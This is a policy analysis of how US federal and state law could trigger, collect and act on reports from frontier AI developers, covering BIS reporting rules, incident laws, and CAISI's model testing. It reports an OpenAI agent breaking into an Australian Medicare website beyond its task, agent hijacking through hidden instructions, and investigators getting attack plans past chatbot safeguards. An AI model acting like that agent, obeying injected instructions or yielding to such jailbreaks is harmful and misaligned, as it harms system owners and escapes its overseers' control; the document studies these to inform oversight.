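Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI is closer to banking than to drugs because developers keep changing their models and running them on behalf of users. The law regulates banks as companies because a failure inside one can make a safe financial product risky overnight. It regulates drugs individually, since a maker's later actions can't usually make a shipped drug riskier.

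They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can provide unpublished facts about making biological weapons. A duty that applied only to the stronger model could miss the weaker one.

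A company trigger also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models and connect them to new tools, so a law that requires a report on every new model has to define which changes count. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any important new abilities it has found in any of its models. The company also remains covered if it uses a training method discovered by one model to build a second, more efficient model below the compute threshold, so nobody has to decide whether the second model should be covered because the first one was.

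Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size. By head count, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small, while an established company that is only experimenting with AI may look large. A test based on AI spending avoids both problems, but not the one raised by their other example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed that a small company can build an influential model.

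Another objection is that a company could divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue to prevent this kind of evasion. But it defines affiliates by control, so a wealthy investor with a minority stake and no control wouldn't push a startup over the revenue threshold.

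### Who escapes

Small firms with strong models fall below revenue and spending thresholds, and may fall below a compute threshold too. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. A capability trigger can cover such a firm, but only if someone tests its model.

**Open-weight releases.** According to Axios, the federal framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. SB 53 does not exempt them, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The federal exclusion spares open developers a review, and agencies can still test published weights without the developer's permission. But if those tests reveal a dangerous ability, it is too late to withhold the model, so excluding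 open models from pre-release testing is hard to defend on security grounds.

A foreign company has little reason to volunteer a model to the NSA. SB 53's definitions don't depend on where a developer is based, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American office or assets. An agency can still test a foreign model with published weights, but for a closed model it has to rely on intelligence or on what it can learn by using the public version.

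### Combining triggers

A law covers fewer developers if they must meet two tests than if meeting either one is enough. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of at least $100 million, so that it wouldn't come to cover more ordinary models as computing got cheaper.

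The EU combines a compute threshold, which creates a presumption, with the Commission's judgment. The Commission can consider a model's benchmark results, training cost, energy use and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Bommasani and colleagues add that a scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models that the numerical thresholds miss.

A US statute could work in stages. Any developer above either a compute or a spending threshold would have to answer basic questions and submit its strongest models for testing. Test results in biology, hacking and research automation would determine which models need closer attention. The agency could also designate a smaller developer if it had written evidence of a dangerous ability. This power is the most open to abuse, so the agency should have to publish its reasons or give Congress a classified explanation,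 and the developer should have a right of appeal.

### Who may update the trigger

The NSA can probably change the cyber threshold faster than any other body could change the triggers discussed here, because the order doesn't require public notice. Outsiders wouldn't know about the change. SB 53's trigger is among the slowest to change. According to the California Assembly analysis, lawmakers replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with yearly recommendations to the legislature. The first are due by January 1, 2027.

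SB 53 directs the officials who write these recommendations to favor definitions that let developers learn their status early, that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. These are good criteria for any trigger. A compute threshold does well on early notice, a revenue test does well on simplicity and verification, and a secret benchmark does badly on all three.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have Commerce's testing center develop and update a definition based on relevant capabilities, in consultation with industry. That would be quicker than amending a statute. But the definition should include fixed levels of dangerous ability, because one that only follows the most advanced models would drop older models that are still dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues also want officials to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. Congress could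 list the permitted measures in the statute and let the agency choose among them after public notice.

### Three invented developers

The table applies six triggers to three invented companies:

- Northgate, a US company, has $40 billion in revenue and spends $12 billion a year on AI research. Its closed model took 4×10^26 operations to train and excels at biology and AI research, but is mediocre at hacking.
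- Larkspur, a US startup, has $20 million in revenue and spends $150 million a year on AI research. Its closed model took 2×10^25 operations and excels at hacking.
- Halden, a foreign company with no US office, has $300 million in revenue and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research. Its open-weight model took 1.5×10^26 operations and also excels at hacking.

| Trigger | Northgate | Larkspur | Halden |
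| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered | Covered, but hard to enforce |
| Cyber threshold in the 2026 order | Not covered | Covered if it volunteers and the NSA director designates the model | Could qualify, but has little reason to volunteer |
| Federal framework, as Axios describes it | Unclear; depends on whether biology counts as a national security risk | Unclear; depends on whether the model counts as state-of-the-art | Not covered, because the model is open |
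| SB 53 (compute and revenue) | Covered, with full duties | Not covered | Covered, with lighter duties that are hard to enforce |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Not covered | Covered, but hard to enforce |
| Staged trigger (compute or spending, plus designation) | Covered | Covered only if the agency finds evidence and designates it | Covered, but hard to enforce; agency can test the published weights |

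## Deciding what companies report and when

Once a trigger requires a developer to report, someone has to write the questions and set the deadlines. Some reports are due on fixed dates, and others are due after an event, such as a security breach. Fixed dates let officials see a developer's plans early, but a company that files a quarterly report in July and discovers a dangerous capability in August can withhold that finding until October. The most detailed federal attempt at regular reporting is the rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 and never finalized. Requirements to report incidents are mainly in state law.

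### The pilot survey and the proposed rule

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its proposed reporting rule, it called its mandatory January 2024 survey a pilot. BIS had sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, so it could reach only developers it already knew about. The proposed rule, as printed in the Federal Register, would instead require any "covered U.S. person" that crossed a threshold to contact BIS. Companies that had answered the survey in full would report only what had changed since.

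The term covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. It could also include universities. Read literally, it would cover an American engineer who conducts a very large training run for a company in Paris. It arguably left out a subsidiary that an American company incorporates in Ireland, because a subsidiary is a separate legal entity rather than a branch. A new rule should say whether a parent company is responsible for its foreign subsidiaries.

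Companies would have had to report if they conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if they acquired or built a large computing cluster. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out to clients in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) that the duty would apply to computing providers as well as AI developers. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models, which had a lower threshold.

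BIS's draft rule defined training to include reinforcement learning from human feedback. But developers would have had to report when a single run exceeded the threshold, and BIS didn't specify whether successive stages counted as one run. A developer that used 8×10^25 operations for pretraining and the same number for reinforcement learning could have argued that it didn't have to report either run. California's law adds later stages to the original total, which avoids this problem.

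### What BIS would have asked

For the quarterly filing, a company only had to tell BIS in a short email that it was doing, or planned to do, one of the two activities. BIS would then send questions on the subjects in the 2023 order: training, the control and protection of model weights, red-team results and any resulting fixes, and anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security.

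BIS was particularly interested in red-team tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, copy and spread itself, or make it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons.

BIS would write the questions separately from the rule and send them with instructions after each notification. This would let officials change the questions as the technology changed, but companies commenting on the draft couldn't see the form they would have to fill in or build their record-keeping around it.

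The rule also didn't require companies to test anything. A developer that ran no red-team tests on biology would have had no biology results to report, so the rule would have produced the least information about the least careful companies. Drafters can easily fix this by asking companies which standard tests they chose not to run, and why.

The list of subjects also omits the location and total computing power of clusters, the two facts about them that the 2023 order specifically required. The list was open-ended, so BIS could still have asked for both, but it is odd to leave required information to a follow-up request.

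### The filing calendar

| Step | When it was due |
| --- | --- |
| Quarterly notification | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
| Corrected version of an incomplete filing | 14 calendar days after BIS's notice |
| Answers to clarifying questions | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |
| Statement that there is nothing to report | Each quarterly date, for seven quarters after the last activity |

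Each notification would cover the next six months. The one due on April 15, for example, would include everything planned until October 15. Because these periods overlap by three months, a run planned well in advance would normally appear in two filings before it started, and officials could see whether the company had enlarged or delayed it between filings. A run planned on short notice could start before BIS knew about it. If a company decided on April 16 to start a run on May 1, BIS would first hear of it on July 15.

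The draft's explanatory text said companies would report what they did in the past quarter and what they planned for the six months after it, but the part of the rule that set the reporting schedule mentioned only planned activities. BIS presumably wanted companies to report both. The draft also gave BIS no deadline for sending its questions, so delays at BIS could have held up the useful part of the report indefinitely.

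BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It expected at most 15 companies to qualify, and split among 15, the work comes to about 333 hours each, or two weeks of one person's time every quarter. At $300 an hour, each company would spend about $100,000 a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $140 million needed to rent chips for a single run at the threshold. BIS gave this round number before it had written the form, but even if the work took several times as long, it wouldn't be a serious burden on companies of this size.

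BIS asked the public how often companies should report, how to collect and store their answers, and where to set the thresholds. The argument for quarterly reports is that a frontier training run lasts months, so an annual report could arrive after the model had been released and replaced. One objection is that most of the facts, such as who holds the weights, rarely change in three months. BIS had partly addressed this objection by letting companies with nothing new to report send a short statement saying so.

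Storing the answers securely is a harder problem. One government office would hold details of several competitors' security arrangements, test failures and plans, making it an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, and confidentiality rules don't prevent theft. The simplest protection is not to collect information that officials can do without. For instance, BIS might need to know that an independent tester had checked a company's defenses, but not which weaknesses the tester found.

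AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) records that the rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024. Two months later, Trump revoked the order it was based on.

### Reporting large clusters

The 2023 order and the BIS proposal both set the line for a cluster at 10^20 operations per second, the theoretical maximum. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 100,000 copies of itself to reach that:

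10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5 = 100,000 chips

Nvidia's H100 is close to that speed, so whether 100,000 of them cross the threshold depends on the numerical precision used to count operations. Nvidia rates the chip at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which puts 100,000 of them at 9.89×10^19, just under the threshold. At their 8-bit rating, the same chips reach about 2×10^20, twice the threshold. The proposal counted operations "for AI training" without specifying a precision. It did exclude *sparsity*, a feature that lets a chip skip some zeros and doubles its advertised speed.

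As chips get faster, a data center needs fewer of them to reach the reporting threshold. Nvidia rates its later B200 at about 2.25×10^15 16-bit operations per second, so around 45,000 of them would be enough. If an agency left the threshold unchanged, it would gradually receive reports on smaller and more ordinary data centers.

The two documents set different thresholds for network speed, which matters because chips can train one model together only if they exchange results quickly. The 2023 order counted machines joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and BIS's draft raised this to 300. Standard H100 clusters use links of 400 gigabits per second and would have qualified under either threshold, while many older clusters with links of 200 would have dropped out under the draft. The draft didn't say whether the speed was per chip, per machine or per cable, so a company near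 the threshold could have argued that its cluster didn't qualify.

BIS also dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data center. It kept the word "transitively", which means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Two sites joined by fast fiber might have counted as one cluster. This was a sensible change because companies now split training among several sites, but BIS should have made it explicitly. The draft still referred to "data center networking", and a company could have argued that a cable between two cities didn't qualify.

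When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the cloud company would report the cluster and the developer would report the training run. An agency could then compare the two reports. If a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had no reported training run, it might be serving customers or training several smaller models, but officials would know whom to ask.

### Foreign customers of cloud companies

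The BIS rule wouldn't have applied to foreign developers who rent American chips from abroad. The Commerce Department tried to cover them with a separate proposal, published on January 29, 2024. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any who trained a large model that could be useful for malicious hacking. They would also have to get the same information from their foreign resellers.

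Many customers rent cloud services partly because the provider doesn't inspect their work, so providers would have to base their reports largely on billing records. Billing records would show very large runs, which matter most here, but could miss a customer that split a run among several accounts. Strict identity checks might also send some foreign customers to non-American clouds, where the US government would learn nothing about them.

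Commerce had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, and which the revocation didn't affect. A later administration could therefore finalize the identity checks under the 2021 order but would need a new basis for the reports on AI training.

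### One developer's year under the proposed rule

This example assumes that the BIS rule had taken effect. Northgate, the invented US company from the comparison of triggers, uses 4×10^26 operations to train a closed model that excels at biology. It trains the model on a new cluster of 120,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
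| January 15 | Northgate notifies BIS that it will take over the cluster in April and start the run in June |
| January 29 | BIS sends questions |
| February 28 | Answers due on the plans, the security of the training and who will hold the weights |
| April 15 | Second notification: Northgate has the cluster, and the run is still planned |
| June 1 | Training starts |
| July 15 | Third notification: the run is under way |
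| September 5 | Training ends after about 96 days |
| September 20 | Northgate's red team finds that the model can guide a novice through difficult steps in making a pathogen |
| October 8 | Northgate adds safeguards and releases the model |
| October 15 | Fourth notification, covering the run that ended in September |
| October 25 | BIS sends questions |
| November 24 | Answers due, including the red-team results |
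| January 15 | Northgate has no new activity and sends the first of seven statements saying so |

The look-ahead works well in this example because BIS learns of the run four and a half months before it starts, which is enough time to arrange testing. But Northgate doesn't have to report the September 20 finding, the most important fact of the year, until 65 days later, when the model has been public for almost seven weeks. A careful company might have told BIS sooner, but Northgate broke no rule by waiting, because nobody had asked it to report earlier.

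Reporting monthly instead of quarterly would shorten the delay but triple the paperwork. A better rule would keep quarterly reports for plans and require companies to report certain test results within a few days of finding them, and always before release. The rule would have to specify those results, for example that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, or companies would disagree about what counts.

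The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already requires a large frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. In the report, the developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Northgate would have to publish that summary by October 8. It could redact details for security reasons, but the public could still read about the model's risks before BIS was entitled to an answer.

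### Incident reports in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The initial report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and the developer may amend it later. The public can also file reports through the same office.

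Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets "another reasonable schedule" and tells the office in writing. The duty is valuable because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside can test it.

The act sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for large frontier developers that fail to report an incident, but none for smaller ones.

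New York's deadline is shorter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. The law firm Davis Polk explains that from January 1, 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. A new office there will run the program. Another firm, Fisher Phillips, says the version Hochul signed in December 2025, before the amendments, gave developers 72 hours to report and required the new office to register them, charge fees and publish annual reports.

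| | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, by Fisher Phillips's account |
| Regular filings with the state | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Registration |
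| What the office publishes or passes on | Yearly anonymized totals, sent to the legislature and the governor from 2027 | Annual reports |

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. A company might see strange activity in its records on the first of the month and spend four weeks deciding whether it was a critical safety incident. If New York's 72 hours start only after that decision, the report could come later than one under California's 15-day deadline. California's wording also allows delay, because a company can argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until it knows what happened. Drafters should start the reporting period when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred.

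Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called this the first such requirement in any state. An auditor with access to internal records can find incidents that the company should have reported but didn't, though an audit won't provide early warning.

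### What the Medicare breach showed about late notice

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. It turned to the Medicare site after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

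OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after OpenAI's email.

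The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying much the same. OpenAI later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

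The delay left a working route into a government server open for about twelve weeks. A human attacker who found the flaw could have used it without an account or password, as the agent had. Services Australia's staff began closing the hole within days of learning about it. Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late, because many organizations delete server logs after a few months. Without those logs, a victim has to take the developer's word for what its agent did.

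Nearly eight of those twelve weeks passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. A reporting deadline can't shorten that period, because a company has to monitor its agents closely enough to notice what they do, which is a separate duty. A deadline could have shortened the remaining 29 days. Counting from August 12, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by August 27, and a 72-hour deadline by August 15.

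OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to be accurate was reasonable, and many companies would have done the same, so an incident law should require a short early report, which may turn out to be partly wrong, and a full report later. SB 53 comes close to this by providing for amended reports, but it makes the second report optional.

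The delay also hurt OpenAI more than the breach did. Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). On September 28 the company apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) described it as conceding that it had bungled its response. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027.

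### Would any American law have required a report?

California's law was in force throughout, but on the published facts it didn't require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach to anyone. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury. The Medicare case involved no theft of weights.
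2. A catastrophic risk results in harm. The act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The breach was nowhere near that.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The published accounts describe an agent hacking an outside website, but not deceiving OpenAI.

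Even if an incident had qualified under California's SB 53, the developer would have reported it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a developer's model breaks into someone else's system, the law doesn't require the developer to tell the system's owner, except perhaps under the 24-hour rule, which applies when lives are at risk.

The narrow definition is defensible because SB 53 is about catastrophes, and a small state office that received a report every time an agent accessed a system without permission might overlook a serious one. But catastrophes are rare, so an office that receives reports only about them will learn very little in most years. California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, could be nearly empty even though AI companies disclosed several break-ins by their own models in 2026.

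At the federal level, the 2026 order doesn't require incident reports, and the Super Intelligence Force can't compel companies to use the early-warning system it is building. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. These operators are the victims, and they can't report a break-in they haven't noticed. Services Australia learned of this break-in from OpenAI.

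No federal agency has a right to California's incident reports either. The state's attorney general or its emergency office may, but need not, send them to the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The governor and the legislature receive yearly totals, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Federal agencies may also hear from developers' employees. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents for telling a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the act.

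A federal agency can receive incident reports without waiting for Congress. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal standard counts as complying with California's, but breaks state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative. The Commerce Department's testing center could therefore publish guidance in which it asks for incident reports, and if a state approved that guidance, state law would make it binding on any developer that opted in.

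This would be quick, and companies might welcome sending one report instead of several. But a state could withdraw its approval, and a developer that preferred the state system could stay with it, so the federal agency would get incomplete information. California might also lose information, because the designated federal standard doesn't have to require that the state get copies.

### Writing a federal incident duty

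A federal reporting duty designed with the Medicare case in mind would apply whenever a model gained unauthorized access to a computer system outside its developer's control, whether or not anyone was hurt. Once the developer had reasonable grounds to believe this had happened, it would have 72 hours to notify a named federal office and the system's owner. A full account could follow within 30 days, the time BIS proposed to allow for answers to its questions.

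The office needs a contact point that someone monitors around the clock. Services Australia had a 24-hour security center, but OpenAI's email sat unread because it went to a different inbox. When the victim is foreign, the federal office could pass the notice to its counterpart abroad, so the developer wouldn't have to work out which foreign agency to contact.

The main practical objection is the volume of reports. Developers run agents billions of times, and some of the agents' actions will be technically unauthorized but harmless, such as opening a page that a website's terms of use put off limits. Companies could report such cases in bulk each quarter and keep the 72-hour notices for agents that run commands on someone else's system, read non-public data or use credentials they shouldn't have. The Medicare agent did at least two of these things.

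## Testing models before release

Companies report only the tests they chose to run on a model, so an agency that wants to know anything else has to test the model itself.

### Why agencies don't rely on company reports

Developers publish the results that suit them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V4 Pro model in April 2026 with scores that put it about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, ran the model on benchmarks it had chosen in advance and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). The two sides used different tests, so the gap doesn't imply that DeepSeek falsified its scores.

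Companies also leave some areas out of the test results they publish. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without publishing benchmark results on hacking, resistance to attackers or the model's safeguards, all of which CAISI tested, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

American companies' safeguards also need outside checks. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite their safeguards. An agency needs tests like this to see what the public version of a model will do for an ordinary user, in addition to tests of what the model can do with weaker safeguards.

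Developers know their models better than any official does, and they can test for months. Government testing is most useful for checking developers' results and covering what they left out.

### How an evaluation works

Testers and the developer first agree on which version of the model the testers get, where it runs and who can read the records. If it runs on the developer's computers, the developer could in principle read every question, which is a serious problem if the questions are classified. Running a copy on government computers avoids this, but then the developer has to trust the government with its most valuable file, the model's weights. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services, but downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on cloud servers it controlled.

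The agreement should also cover safeguards. *System-level* safeguards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. *Model-level* safeguards are refusals the developer has trained into the model. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that had the system-level safeguards turned off but kept the trained refusals. A model that refused some tasks could therefore have scored below its real ability.

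Next, the testers choose threat areas. The center's mission includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but the GLM-5.2 assessment is much stronger on cybersecurity than on the other two. In biology, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were accurate. The assessment therefore doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a biological weapon, though CAISI may have had good reason not to publish that.

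The tasks have to resemble the real danger and still be possible to score. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and is scored on how much control it can gain with the most powerful attack it can build. Outsiders can check a public benchmark, but a developer may have trained a model on it, deliberately or not. CAISI therefore also uses PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden test cases check the result.

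Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call *elicitation*. For long tasks, they put the model in a software loop that lets it run a command, see the result and try again. They also decide how much work to allow. CAISI's limit for PortBench was one million *weighted tokens*. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and each token of total input, including repeats, adds 0.02. Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens, reads a million new ones and rereads its notes until its total input reaches ten million. It has used 400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens, so it has 170,000 left.

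Small choices in how a test is set up can change a model's score. On the mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a short instruction from Z.ai on how to lay out answers. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks to check that it had set the model up properly. Every tester should do this, because low scores caused by a faulty setup can be mistaken for those of a weak model.

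Testers need a baseline to interpret a model's score. The easiest baseline is an earlier model, since testers only have to run the same tasks again. This comparison shows whether the new model is better, but not whether it is dangerous. Testing for danger requires people, as in an *uplift* study, where one group of novices attempts a difficult task with the model and another attempts it with only ordinary internet access. Recruiting and training volunteers takes weeks, and for weapons work the task has to be a harmless substitute. Both of CAISI's 2026 assessments compare models with other models. The nearest thing to a human baseline in either is GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark of questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

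Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found. The 2024 agreements provided for feedback on possible safety improvements. Developers can often spot setup errors that the testers missed, and they should be able to correct those errors but not rewrite the conclusions. The White House's 2026 order doesn't guarantee feedback, so a developer could lend the government a model for a month and learn very little from the tests.

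### The Commerce center's record

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing testing agreements. By then, its director said, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. The total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, because a few days of automated tests and a long study each count as one.

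Most of those evaluations are not public. In late 2024, the center and its British counterpart published joint reports on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since autumn 2025, the center's detailed public reports have included four on Chinese models: one on several DeepSeek models, which NIST announced, one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the two from 2026.

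In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, so the pause either was short or didn't apply to Chinese models.

### Two assessments of Chinese models

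The scores below are percentages from the GLM-5.2 assessment, which also includes DeepSeek V4 Pro. Higher scores are better. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable program.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
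| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The mathematics and science rows barely help rank these models, because all of them get almost everything right. The models differ more in hacking and on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as the two strongest American models. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

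To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called *item response theory*. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

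CAISI converts these scores into a time lag by finding the American model at the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The four-month figure is probably the most useful one for planning the defense of a hospital's network.

The lags are uncertain. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, but two, hacking and abstract reasoning, each had a single benchmark. CAISI ran only some of the tasks in the hacking benchmark and estimated the results for the rest. Fixing the benchmarks in advance prevented CAISI from picking ones that made DeepSeek look bad, but a different reasonable set could have produced a lag of six or ten months.

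In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks without any stated bad intent. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its refusals, so these results show only how easily someone can misuse it through prompting alone.

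CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for a user. None of 31 published attacks worked on GLM-5.2. In the 2025 evaluation, by contrast, DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

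The center's job includes promoting American technology, which could bias its results. When the 2025 evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates". At the time, GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. By 2026 the finding on cost had reversed, and CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. This is some evidence that the testers report what they find, even when it doesn't favor American models.

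### The 30 days before trusted partners get the model

The 2026 order gives the government a second way to access American models that are strong at hacking. A developer can ask officials whether its model qualifies. If they decide it does, the developer can let them test it for up to 30 days before it goes to *trusted partners*, organizations that receive it early so they can strengthen their defenses.

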